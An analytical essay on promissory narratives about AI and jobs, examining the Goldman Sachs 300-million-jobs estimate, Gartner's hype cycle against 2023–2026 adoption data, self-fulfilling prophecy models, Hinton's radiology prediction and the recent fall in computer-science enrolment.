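Brennen, Howard and Nielsen argue that these techniques together create the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that can supposedly solve nearly any problem. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any intellectual task a human can. News coverage can group a translation program, a chess engine and a warehouse robot under the name "AI", as if one system had all their abilities. Rehak (2025) complains in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that people in politics also call almost any digital system AI.

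This criticism was of coverage before ChatGPT, and it's weaker now that a single model can write contracts, translate them and operate office software. It also relies on a close reading of articles, which can't establish how much of them readers believed.

### How people responded to the figure

The figure had changed again by the law workshop in July 2023, where the participant who cited it said that, according to Goldman Sachs, AI "will" take away over 300 million jobs "in the coming years". The economists had written "could" and had given no date by which the jobs would be automated. Woodruff and colleagues note that press coverage often left unclear whether the figure was for the US or the world, which helps explain why another participant applied it to the US alone.

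One of the lawyers questioned the number, saying that firms such as McKinsey had looked into predictions of this kind and found them wrong far more often than right. The lawyer then proposed 50 million as a more realistic figure and said that even this would have ripple effects throughout society. Nobody in the exchange asked what Goldman Sachs had measured. The participants lowered the original figure but still used it as their starting point.

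They were also frightened. The participant who had suggested 50 million imagined people asking whether they were among the 300 million, and the one who had brought up the figure found it "concerning". So people can discount a promise heavily and still feel they have to respond to it, as van Lente and Rip's account would predict. But a worried remark in a workshop is a small response, and there is no record of any of these lawyers changing their plans because of the figure.

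The BBC's article also quoted the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, who said the government wanted AI to complement work, "making our jobs better, rather than taking them away". This was a promise too, and voters could later ask whether the government had kept it. Donelan was not necessarily responding to Goldman Sachs, since the government was already trying to attract AI investment and reassure the public.

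### Who had to deliver

It is harder to find a shared agenda or a requirement that came from the 300 million figure itself. The clearest evidence concerns investment, where developers' promises about AI were becoming a list of things their customers had to buy. In August 2023, Briggs and his colleague Devesh Kodnani wrote that AI could greatly raise productivity, but that businesses would first have to spend heavily on equipment, software and skills, as reported in Goldman Sachs' *AI investment forecast to approach $200 billion globally by 2025*. They expected most of this spending to come before adoption, according to Zawya's *Investment in AI could hit $200bln globally by 2025*.

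In the March report, Hatzius and colleagues found that companies whose managers mentioned AI more often on calls with investors later increased their capital investment. This doesn't prove that the talk caused the spending, since a manager who has already decided to buy AI systems will naturally mention them.

Goldman Sachs faced no comparable requirement. Its economists had not been funded to automate the 300 million jobs they estimated were exposed, and their estimate was very hard to prove wrong because it gave no date. The bank later made a forecast that people can check. In *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, Briggs and Kodnani predicted a measurable effect on US output from 2027, with growth 0.4 percentage points higher by 2034.

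Neil Pollock and Robin Williams use the term "promissory organisations" for organisations that earn their income from expectations. Their study, *The Business of Expectations* (2010), examines industry analysts, especially Gartner, the advisory firm behind the hype cycle. These analysts sell their views of emerging technologies and suppliers to companies deciding what to buy. If an influential analyst tells clients that a good accounting system needs AI agents, suppliers have a reason to add some, whether or not any accountant has asked for them. The analyst's opinion about the future then becomes a requirement, even though nobody has set up a research programme.

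Pollock and Williams's main addition to the theory is that expectations are products that analysts make and sell to clients. Analysts have some reason to be accurate, because a client who keeps getting bad advice can leave, but they also have a reason to keep finding new technologies that clients need advice about. Clients may find it hard to tell good forecasts from bad ones if all their competitors follow the same analyst, since a forecast may then come true because they all acted on it.

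A bank's position is slightly different because its forecasts also help sell its other services. Goldman Sachs discloses that it pays its analysts partly according to the bank's profitability, which includes investment banking revenues. On the same page, the economists certify that the report accurately reflects their personal views, which can be true even with this pay arrangement.

### When the head of an AI company warns of job losses

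Promises are usually about good things, but in May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He wanted governments and other AI companies to stop sugar-coating the danger.

Amodei's forecast was a promissory narrative by the definition used here, because he publicly described what the technology would do and asked people to prepare for it. It was also a precaution, since preparing is meant to reduce the harm. It could be both because a technology can only take over half of entry-level office jobs if it's very capable. An investor may hear that Anthropic's products will soon do work that companies now pay salaries for, while a legislator may hear that unemployment insurance needs more money.

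The obligations also differ between the two audiences. Investors who put in money because of the forecast will expect Anthropic to build systems that can do the work. Legislators who believe the warning have to find money for the people who lose their jobs. The prediction does not itself require the company to prevent those losses, so it matters whether the person giving the warning proposes to bear any of the cost. Amodei suggested a tax on AI companies' revenue in the interview, but suggesting a tax is a much smaller commitment than paying one. A developer that delayed its own product because of the danger would give stronger evidence that it meant the warning as a precaution.

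People with no AI to sell give similar warnings. In March 2024 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, published *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI*, whose full title added "unless government acts". The condition was central to the warning because the think tank wanted the government to change its policy. Anghel (2024) reported in the first sentence of *AI ‘apocalypse’ could wipe out 8 million jobs in the U.K* that the estimate assumed current policy, but the headline left this out. A reader who saw only the headline would have learned about a coming disaster but missed the choice the think tank was trying to put to the government.

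### The case against such warnings

Critics in the sociology of expectations object to how these warnings distribute power. Vicsek complained that experts write as if the technology acts by itself, and "AI will eliminate half of entry-level jobs" does this by leaving out the managers who would cut the jobs. Vicsek recommended building several scenarios instead of one forecast, and "backcasting", in which people choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. A union might start from an office in which juniors still learn the trade and ask what employers would have to agree to this year.

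Ordinary hype concerns a particular product and usually fades when the product disappoints. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* describes "deep hype", a long-term form of overpromising about the transformation of civilisation, set so far in an undefined future that nobody can check it. It argues that uncertainty about what AGI is, what it will be for, when it will arrive and how it will make money sustains deep hype, because promoters can move to another version of the promise if one disappoints.

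Warnings of danger can also help sustain deep hype. In May 2023 Sam Altman warned the US Senate about the dangers of advanced AI while running a company trying to build it. Another of his ventures, Worldcoin, offered an identity and payment system for a world transformed by AI. *Deep Hype* treats this as one entrepreneur supplying both the problem and the solution.

The concept fits visions of limitless abundance better than it fits Amodei's warning, which included a number and a deadline. It also doesn't fit every prediction about AGI. *Deep Hype* itself cites a 2011 estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. That estimate has a fixed date rather than an undefined future, although one outcome can't prove a 50% estimate wrong and people may disagree about what counts as AGI.

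Barkett identifies another technique that bears on warnings in the essays by Altman and Amodei. Both executives concede real risks within a story that ends well, and the concession makes the story more believable. They also make prophecies after denying that they are prophets. If such essays help to create their writers' authority, as Barkett argues, disclosure rules won't be enough to limit it, because a company could disclose all its financial interests and still have that authority.

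### Self-interest, sincerity and truth

None of these critics has shown that the warnings are false, and most of their arguments are not about whether they are. Who benefits from a warning, whether the speaker believes it and whether it is correct are separate questions. A roofer who warns that a roof is about to leak wants the work and may well be sincere, but only an inspection of the roof can show whether the warning is correct.

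Self-interest does affect how much weight a warning deserves. Let p be the probability that an executive would warn of mass job loss if it really were coming, and q the probability that the executive would give the same warning if it weren't. Someone who hears the warning should then update as follows:

odds after = odds before × p/q

Suppose a listener starts with a 20% probability of mass job loss, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If an executive has a 90% chance of giving the warning when it's true and a 60% chance when it's false, hearing it raises the odds by half, to 0.375, and the probability to about 27%. If the executive is equally likely to give the warning either way, the probability stays at 20%. The warning should lower the probability only if the listener thinks executives are more likely to give it when it's false.

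A warning is more credible if it could hurt the speaker, for example by scaring customers or prompting legislators to draft laws. Executives would be less likely to give such a warning if they didn't believe it. But a sincere warning can still be wrong, because people who build a technology can overestimate how quickly offices will change.

The long record of failed predictions is another reason for doubt. Rehak quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who complained in 1972 of reading every day that computers "will soon be able to take over our jobs". People who ignored those predictions did well for decades. Rehak's case for continuing to ignore such predictions is weaker, because it relies partly on describing language models as systems that recombine text without real competence. That description is hard to reconcile with agents that complete a day's programming on their own. Given this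 history, it is reasonable to start from a low probability and raise it based on evidence of what the systems can now do. Amodei's prediction can be checked against employment figures, and the longest period he allowed ends in May 2030.

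## Hype cycles: what the curve claims and how well it fits AI

A **hype cycle** is the claimed pattern in which expectations for a technology rise steeply, collapse and then settle as it matures. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, drew the best-known version in 1995, and the firm has since published over a hundred different charts based on it. Someone who believes in the curve will think today's forecasts about AI and jobs are too high and will expect a backlash before AI quietly becomes useful.

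### The five phases

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe five phases:

1. Technology Trigger. A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity, usually before anyone can buy a usable product.
2. Peak of Inflated Expectations. Start-ups crowd in, and a growing number of companies look into the technology, though most don't act yet.
3. Trough of Disillusionment. Some early trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and weaker suppliers merge or close. Others keep improving their products.
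4. Slope of Enlightenment. Companies learn where the technology helps. When this phase starts, often far fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted it.
5. Plateau of Productivity. Mainstream adoption begins, at roughly 30% of the target audience.

It is unclear what the height of the curve measures. Linden and Fenn label the vertical axis "visibility", while later versions label it "expectations". These can move in opposite directions, since a scandal makes a technology more visible but lowers expectations of it. Gartner's analysts decide each technology's position by consensus. According to Linden and Fenn, they rely mainly on the amount of hype for a new technology and give more weight to performance and adoption as it matures, so height measures different things at different stages. Each technology also has its own scale, so two technologies at the same height may have received very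 different amounts of coverage.

### Three claims in one curve

People who cite the hype cycle often treat three claims as one. The attention claim is that publicity rises steeply and then falls. The investment claim is that money follows publicity up and down. The adoption claim is that organisations only start to get real use from a technology after the disappointment. If newspapers lost interest in AI while companies bought more of it, the attention claim would be true and the other two false.

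For hydrogen, money did follow attention as hype grew. Bakker and Budde, in *Technological hype and disappointment*, found that excitement about hydrogen and fuel cells set off a real innovation race. Hype can do this by getting companies to stop waiting for each other to go first. The later disappointment did more damage in some settings than in others.

Funding can also fall much faster than the smooth curve suggests. In *Hope Against Hype*, Brown (2003) uses van Lente's explanation that promoters have to praise a technology more loudly as doubts grow, until they can't keep it up and expectations collapse. In British xenotransplantation, the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the firm Imutran "almost overnight".

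### Tests of the curve

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They tested three (tidal power, solar panels and a method of turning coal into gas before burning it) against counts of news articles and internet searches. As a result, they strongly criticised Gartner's method and recommended a mathematical model so that analysts could calculate a technology's position on the curve instead of agreeing on one. Three technologies are a small sample, and counts of articles and searches can test only the curve's claim about attention.

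Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's records and found inconsistencies between its reports. They still suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop, without assuming that every technology goes through all three.

Van Lente, Spitters and Peine reached a similar conclusion in *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), which covered internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. They found that the pattern of hype varied a lot between the three, and that how well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels interacted, such as those for a single project and those for the whole field. Three cases can't show how common each pattern is, but they do show that Gartner's shape isn't universal.

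### Technologies that never had a peak

Gartner's analysts choose technologies that clients are likely to ask about, which tend to be those already getting publicity. This can make the curve look more reliable than it is. Suppose 40 out of 100 new technologies get a burst of publicity and then disappoint people. Ten of these recover and become widely used, while 30 disappear. Of the other 60, 15 become widely used without a burst of publicity. Someone who charts only the 40 will find that every success went through a trough, although 15 of the 25 successes overall didn't.

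Even without a cycle, publicity would also tend to fall after analysts chose a technology, because they chose it when coverage was unusually high. Some technologies leave the chart too early for anyone to check the rest of the curve. Linden and Fenn say that a normal technology takes five to eight years to complete the cycle, but Gartner has since limited technologies on at least one chart to three years, to make room for new ones.

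Linden and Fenn recognise exceptions. They describe "fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, which skip the peak and trough, and "phoenix" technologies, such as artificial intelligence, which go through enthusiasm and disappointment repeatedly. These categories make the guide more realistic, but they also make the model very hard to prove wrong, because it could classify AI as fast-track if it spread without a trough or as a phoenix if it had three.

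### Business use from 2023 to 2026

Gartner placed generative AI at the Peak of Inflated Expectations in 2023, just past it in 2024, and in the Trough of Disillusionment in 2025. In January 2026 it said AI in general would be in the trough throughout the year.

The best public record of AI use by US businesses over these years is the Census Bureau's survey of firms, conducted every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Kent Applied, a consultancy, tabulates the newer results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

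| Year | Gartner's placement | US firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Generative AI at the peak | 3.7% (September) |
| 2024 | Generative AI past the peak | about 5% (February) |
| 2025 | Generative AI in the trough | about 10% (late 2025), then 17.8% (mid-December, broader question) |
| 2026 | AI in general in the trough | 24.6% (early October), then 25.0% (1 November, reworded question) |

The jump in late 2025 came mostly from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about "any of its business functions", so a furniture maker that used AI only to answer emails could now say yes. In October 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison (2026), in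 *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, wondered whether this would confuse firms, but the overall figure barely moved.

A rough way around the first change is to measure growth separately under each question and multiply the results:

(10 ÷ 3.7) × (24.6 ÷ 17.3) ≈ 2.7 × 1.4 ≈ 3.8

The first result under the broader question is 17.3%. By this estimate, use grew almost fourfold in three years, whereas comparing 3.7% directly with 25.0% would suggest nearly sevenfold growth. The estimate assumes that the kinds of use each question captures grew at similar rates.

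### Whether use fell when commentary turned sour

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". The rate among firms with at least 250 employees had slipped from around 14% to 12% over the summer. The Bureau stopped asking the old question soon afterward, so we can't know how long the dip would have lasted. When Willison updated the chart a year later, the rate for these firms under the broader question was 40.7%, up from about 30% in February.

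Across firms of all sizes, AI adoption grew more slowly but did not fall. The Federal Reserve (2026) calculated that adoption had grown by 3.9 percentage points in the year before the Census Bureau changed its question, with slower growth in the second quarter of 2025. Firms also didn't seem disillusioned about their own plans. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months. By the autumn about 25% were using it, so if anything firms had underestimated their adoption.

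Other measures are much higher. More than half of the businesses in an index from Ramp, which handles corporate spending, were paying for AI in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes a steady rise since ChatGPT's release. The index leaves out free tools and AI built into other software, but Ramp's customers may not be typical firms. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues put the figure at 69%.

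By Linden and Fenn's numbers, AI adoption is too high for the stage Gartner assigned it. They expected a technology to leave the trough with fewer than 5% of potential users and to reach the plateau at about 30%. The Census figure is already close to 30% and Ramp's is well above it, in a year when Gartner said AI was in the trough.

Gartner could reply that these surveys count firms that barely use AI, and that most of the surveys ask about AI in general, not just generative AI. A Gartner survey found that only 22% of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or taken an "AI-first" approach. A firm where two people use a chatbot counts as an adopter in the Census but probably wouldn't be in that 22%. The objection is fair, and the adoption claim may still hold for deep use. Gartner would then need to specify what level of deep use marks each phase, because its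 published thresholds are for adoption.

### Money and attention

Spending on AI has not followed the curve down so far. Gartner, which placed AI in the trough, forecast in September 2026 that the world would spend $2.7 trillion on it that year, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*. That would be up by about half from the roughly $1.8 trillion the forecast implies for 2025.

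Two Gartner analysts nevertheless said at the company's annual symposium that neither AI nor its main developers were mature enough for corporate use, according to ServerNews' *Gartner* (2026). In October, Gartner (2026) warned that over $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030 if the current pace continued. Impairment means that owners have to write down assets that earn less than expected. Data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return.

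Rising investment in 2026 shows that disappointment hasn't yet reduced spending, but Brown's account of sudden collapses suggests that investment might look much the same in the year before a crash. A sharp fall in 2027 or 2028 would support the investment claim, although the delay would be much longer than the curve implies.

The attention claim is hard to test because the result depends on what counts as the same technology. In 2025 Gartner put generative AI in the trough and AI agents at the peak, even though today's agents run on generative models. A count of articles containing "generative AI" could therefore fall while coverage of AI overall grew. Konrad and Alvial Palavicino (2016), in *Evolving Patterns of Governance of and By Expectations*, found something similar with graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. They described a "hype wave" moving between science, policy and markets,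 which a single curve over time doesn't capture.

An article about an AI bubble adds to AI's visibility even if it lowers expectations, so a proper test would count articles by month and sort them by tone. Linden and Fenn expected that during the trough the media would lose interest, apart from "a few cautionary tales". That seems very unlikely to have happened by September 2026, when a US executive order inaugurated an "era of super intelligence".

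### Better models during the trough

AI systems improved greatly during the supposed period of disappointment, as simple chatbots gave way to agents. This alone doesn't contradict the hype cycle, because Linden and Fenn expected suppliers to improve their products in the trough. They also allowed for several rounds of hype before serious growth.

A position on the curve is supposed to tell a buyer what to do, but this guidance works only if the technology stays roughly the same while people learn about it. Suppose an accounting firm tried a chatbot in 2023, found that it invented tax rules, and decided to wait for the "slope of enlightenment". By 2026 the firm would be judging agents by the faults of a much weaker product. It would learn more by repeating the trial every few months than by looking up where Gartner had placed generative AI.

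### The curve as a guide to buying

A defender of the hype cycle can accept most of this and still think the curve is useful. Gartner presents it as a way for clients to learn about a technology and decide when to buy, given their tolerance for risk. A bold company might buy early, while a moderate one would ask for a cost-benefit analysis first. The curve gives companies a shared story, so a manager can tell the board "we'll wait until after the trough" and be understood. It may also discourage panic buying and stop companies from giving up on a technology because one trial failed.

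There is some evidence that people use it this way. Steinert and Leifer criticize the model but describe it as a strong influence on large companies' investment decisions. Gartner analysts have told researchers that some big US banks allocated their innovation budgets partly by the charts, and that suppliers changed their plans to fit them. One analyst recalled clients who had bought a technology early because of its position on the curve and then couldn't deploy it. But these are the recollections of analysts whose job is to sell such advice.

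If managers do time their purchases by the chart, it could be performative. Placing AI in the trough might persuade cautious firms to wait, which would cost suppliers sales and make the trough real. To find out, researchers could compare Gartner's subscribers with similar firms that don't subscribe, before and after a technology changes position:

effect = (change among subscribers) − (change among non-subscribers)

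If the share of subscribers buying the technology fell from 20% to 14%, and the share of non-subscribers from 12% to 11%, the estimated effect would be −6 − (−1) = −5 percentage points. The comparison would be most convincing when Gartner removed a technology only because its three years were up, since bad news about the technology could not then explain the difference. Even a large effect would show only that the chart affects when firms buy. To show that it helps them, researchers would also need to find that subscribers abandoned fewer projects or got more from the ones they kept.

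## Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions about jobs

If Gartner's chart did cause the trough it predicted, it would be a **self-fulfilling prophecy**, a prediction that comes true because people believed it and acted on it. A **self-defeating prophecy** fails for the same reason. For example, a warning that a city will run short of nurses may attract so many students to nursing that the shortage never happens.

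### Merton's definition

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", which he defined as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) describes a fictional bank that is solvent in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it isn't. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it can't turn all its assets into cash at once.

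By this definition, the belief has to be false when people first hold it. If the bank had already been insolvent, the rumour would only have sped up its collapse.

Suppose an insurer stops hiring junior claims handlers because its managers believe AI will do the work by 2028. If AI can do the work by then, the managers were right. If it can't, the insurer may buy the AI system anyway and put up with its mistakes, because it has no trained staff to replace the people who retire. Only the second case fits Merton's definition, but the two look much the same from outside, since the insurer ends up with few junior staff and a lot of AI in both. Merton wrote of a "reign of error" because whoever made the prediction can cite the outcome as proof that they were right from the start.

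Merton's main subject was racial discrimination, and there he could tell the two cases apart. White trade unionists excluded Black workers from their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. With few other jobs open to them, many Black workers did take jobs from employers whose staff were on strike. Merton argued that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, because strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions began to admit Black workers. A similar test for AI would compare the insurer with others that kept training juniors. If their juniors were still doing useful work in 2028, the first insurer's belief was probably false.

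### MacKenzie's grades of performativity

Merton mentions the self-defeating kind only in a footnote, where he calls it the "suicidal prophecy". Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), a book about financial markets, covers both directions by dividing performativity into grades:

- Generic performativity: people use a theory or forecast in practice.
- Effective performativity: their use of it changes what happens.
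- Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes: the change makes the world more like the theory.
- Counterperformativity: the change makes the world less like the theory.

MacKenzie's main example is a formula for pricing stock options that economists published in 1973. Traders began to carry sheets of prices calculated from it, and market prices moved closer to the formula. After the stock market crash of 1987, they moved away again. MacKenzie didn't think prices would have moved toward just any formula that important enough people proposed, since traders who relied on a bad one would have lost money.

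*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists Barnesian performativity among the later names for Merton's concept. The two concepts overlap, but MacKenzie doesn't require the theory to start out false. That makes his grades of performativity easier to apply to AI, where nobody knows yet which forecasts are false. MacKenzie and Bamford have since used counterperformativity to study mathematical models in finance.

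Much of the evidence about AI forecasts, such as the lawyers' discussion of the 300 million figure, reaches only the first grade.

### A model of feedback

Economists asked whether a published forecast can be correct if people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied forecasts of market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election polls the same year.

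Let p be a published forecast of the share of firms that will adopt AI, and R(p) the share that do adopt it after hearing the forecast. The forecast comes true only if

R(p) = p

At least one such forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes adoption jump. Adoption can't be below 0 or above 1, so R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. It must therefore equal zero for some p from 0 to 1.

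Suppose that firms copy each other, so that

R(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p

If a consultancy forecasts 50% adoption, actual adoption will be 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 40%. Only a forecast of 25% comes true, since 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. But if firms that hear no forecast act as if they had heard a forecast of zero, adoption would have been only 10% without the consultancy. Its forecast was ten points too high and still quadrupled adoption, so a forecast's accuracy is a very poor measure of its influence.

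Now suppose that firms expect less advantage from a tool when all their competitors have it:

R(p) = 0.5 − 0.6p

Without a forecast, half of firms adopt. If a consultancy correctly works this out and publishes a forecast of 50%, the publication lowers adoption to 20%. A published forecast would have to be about 31% to come true.

To find the correct forecast, the forecaster has to know R, including how many people will believe the forecast. In the first example, if only half of firms took notice, R would be 0.1 + 0.3p and the correct forecast would fall from 25% to about 14%. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that forecasters may never learn the correct forecast even when it exists.

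Sometimes no published forecast can be correct. Suppose legislators restrict AI whenever the published adoption forecast is 50% or more, which holds adoption to 20%, and adoption otherwise reaches 70%. Every forecast below 50% is then too low, and every forecast of 50% or more is too high. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one correct forecast exists in most self-defeating cases. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

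### Tipping points

Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect traffic. Employers who buy AI to keep up with competitors may be trackers, while a student who avoids a crowded profession is a hermit.

With enough trackers, a small difference in what firms expect can decide whether adoption rises or falls. Let R, the share of firms that adopt, be 0.1 when the expected share p is below 0.3, then rise as 0.1 + 2(p − 0.3) until p reaches 0.65, and stay at 0.8 after that. Each year, firms expect the previous year's adoption rate. If they start by expecting 45% adoption, actual adoption is 40% in the first year, then 30%, then 10%, where it stays. If they start by expecting 55%, it is 60%, then 70%, then 80%, where it stays.

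Three forecasts are self-consistent here (10%, 50% and 80%), but 50% is unstable because any small error grows. A consultancy that everyone believes could bring about either 10% or 80% by announcing it. Palacio-Vera similarly finds that, among trackers, a fully believed forecaster can make a correct public prediction even when a correct private one is impossible, so the main obstacle is credibility.

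These formulas are illustrations, and nobody has measured R for AI at work. The surveys of US firms described earlier show AI use growing steadily, which could happen with or without such feedback.

### Separating the gap from the levels

So far everyone has held the same expectation. Suppose instead that employers expect e and workers expect w, each between 0 and 1, and that

share of firms buying AI = 0.1 + 0.8e

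share of their staff using it = 0.2 + 0.6w

If firms are the same size and buy AI for everyone, multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all workers who use it.

| Employers expect (e) | Workers expect (w) | Firms buying | Staff using it there | All workers using AI | All workers with unused AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 74% | 32% | 24% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
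| 0.2 | 0.2 | 26% | 32% | 8% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 74% | 68% | 50% | 24% |

The first two rows have the same average expectation and almost the same overall use, even though one has a wide gap and the other has none. Where there is a gap, heavy buying makes up for low use. But the gap increases waste, because twice as many workers have software they don't open.

Closing the gap could also either raise or lower use, depending on whose expectations changed. If workers came to expect as much as employers, use would rise from 24% to 50%. If employers came to expect as little as workers, it would fall to 8%. So a company that surveys its managers and staff and finds a gap of 0.6 can't tell from that number alone whether to expect high or low use.

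The model leaves out any effect of one group on the other. An anticipatory layoff, a job cut made because of what AI is expected to do, might well change how the remaining staff feel about the technology, in which case e would affect w.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would interpret medical scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

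Hospitals kept training radiologists. In 2025 US programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology, 4% more than the year before, Deena Mousa reported that year in *Works in Progress*. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same period, so the real increase was about a tenth. By then, US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, which uses AI widely, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

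The prediction didn't fulfil itself. It could have defeated itself if frightened students had avoided radiology and the resulting shortage had pushed up pay. There is some evidence that fear did deter students. Bo Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 Canadian medical students for a 2019 paper and found that anxiety about AI put off about one in six of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first.

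But training places grew, so Hinton's advice probably didn't raise pay by causing a shortage of them. Hospitals and public funders, not students, also decide how many places there are, and they can fill a place with a second-choice applicant. In the model, R is almost flat when the people who believe a forecast don't control the outcome. The simpler explanation is that demand for scans kept growing, and that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa adds that the tools often performed worse in hospitals than in tests, and that regulators and insurers were reluctant to let them work alone.

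This history is of limited use to a student choosing a specialty now, because someone who starts training in 2026 will finish in the early 2030s and work alongside much better systems than those of 2025.

### The fall in computer science enrolment

In autumn 2026, US enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Enrolment in health subjects rose at all three. Palmer and Knott (2026) explain in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* that the figures may change in January because only about 46% of institutions had sent in data.

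The decline had begun a year earlier, in autumn 2025, when computer-science enrolment at four-year colleges fell 8.1%, from about 659,700 students to 606,100, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. Together the two falls come to almost a fifth (0.919 × 0.876 ≈ 0.805).

Students may be avoiding computing because they heard that AI would replace programmers. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a Goldman Sachs analysis that supports this explanation. Enrolment in computer science and in computer programming each fell by more than 10% in 2025–26, while healthcare and engineering grew by about 3% on average. The economists found no such pattern before 2024–25. In a poll by the Lumina Foundation and Gallup, 16% of bachelor's students said they had already changed their field because of AI.

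The poll didn't ask which way they had moved, so Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, grouped degrees by how much of their graduates' typical work AI could do. Enrolment in the most exposed group was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, because growth in subjects such as engineering outweighed the fall in computer science. Across all degrees, more exposed subjects tended to do worse between 2024 and 2025, but the trend fell just short of statistical significance. The estimate was 1.9 times its standard error, and the usual threshold is about 2, so this result is less at odds with Goldman Sachs's than it first appears.

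Light (2026), in *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, found a small but significant effect. Using course records from 1,019 colleges, Light compared subjects within the same college before and after ChatGPT. By 2025–26, enrolment had fallen by about 1.5% more in a subject that was one standard deviation more exposed to AI, roughly the difference between sociology and computer science. Enrolment in computer science fell by much more than that, so general exposure to AI can't explain most of its decline. However, students may judge exposure differently from researchers, because they have heard for years that AI writes code and much less about what it does to mechanical engineering.

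Several other explanations are at least as plausible as fear of AI:

- **The job market.** Software job postings on the site Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. By 2026 about 7.1% of recent computing graduates were unemployed, partly because so many students had enrolled during the boom, according to Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*. A student whose older sister sent out hundreds of applications without a reply doesn't need a forecast to be put off.
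- **Pay.** Wilkie-Rogers (2026), in *Computer Science Has Hit Its High Water Mark*, finds that starting salaries in computer science are losing their lead over those in other technical subjects, and that students are moving towards finance and mechanical engineering.
- **Related subjects.** Officials at Berkeley told TechSpot that data science and similar degrees may be absorbing some of the change. Fortune (2026) reported in August that students from many subjects were taking AI courses and minors. A student who switches from computer science to biology with an AI minor adds to the decline, but may be expecting more from AI.
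- **Graduate funding.** New limits on federal loans for graduate students took effect in 2026. New full-time enrolment across science, engineering and health graduate programmes had already fallen by about 10% between 2024 and 2025, as Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reports, so the graduate decline isn't only about computing.

Computer science also has a history of booms and busts. Light notes that the fall in 2025–26 was much smaller than the one after the dot-com crash of the early 2000s, when nobody was worried about AI writing software. Light's data end before the larger fall in 2026.

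These explanations also partly involve expectations. AI may be one reason the job market is weak, and a student who looks at today's salaries uses them to guess what a graduate will earn in 2030. But that student isn't acting on a published forecast. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a survey of students in Europe, found that generative AI had very little influence on whether high-school students chose computing. Attitudes may have changed since then, and may differ in the US.

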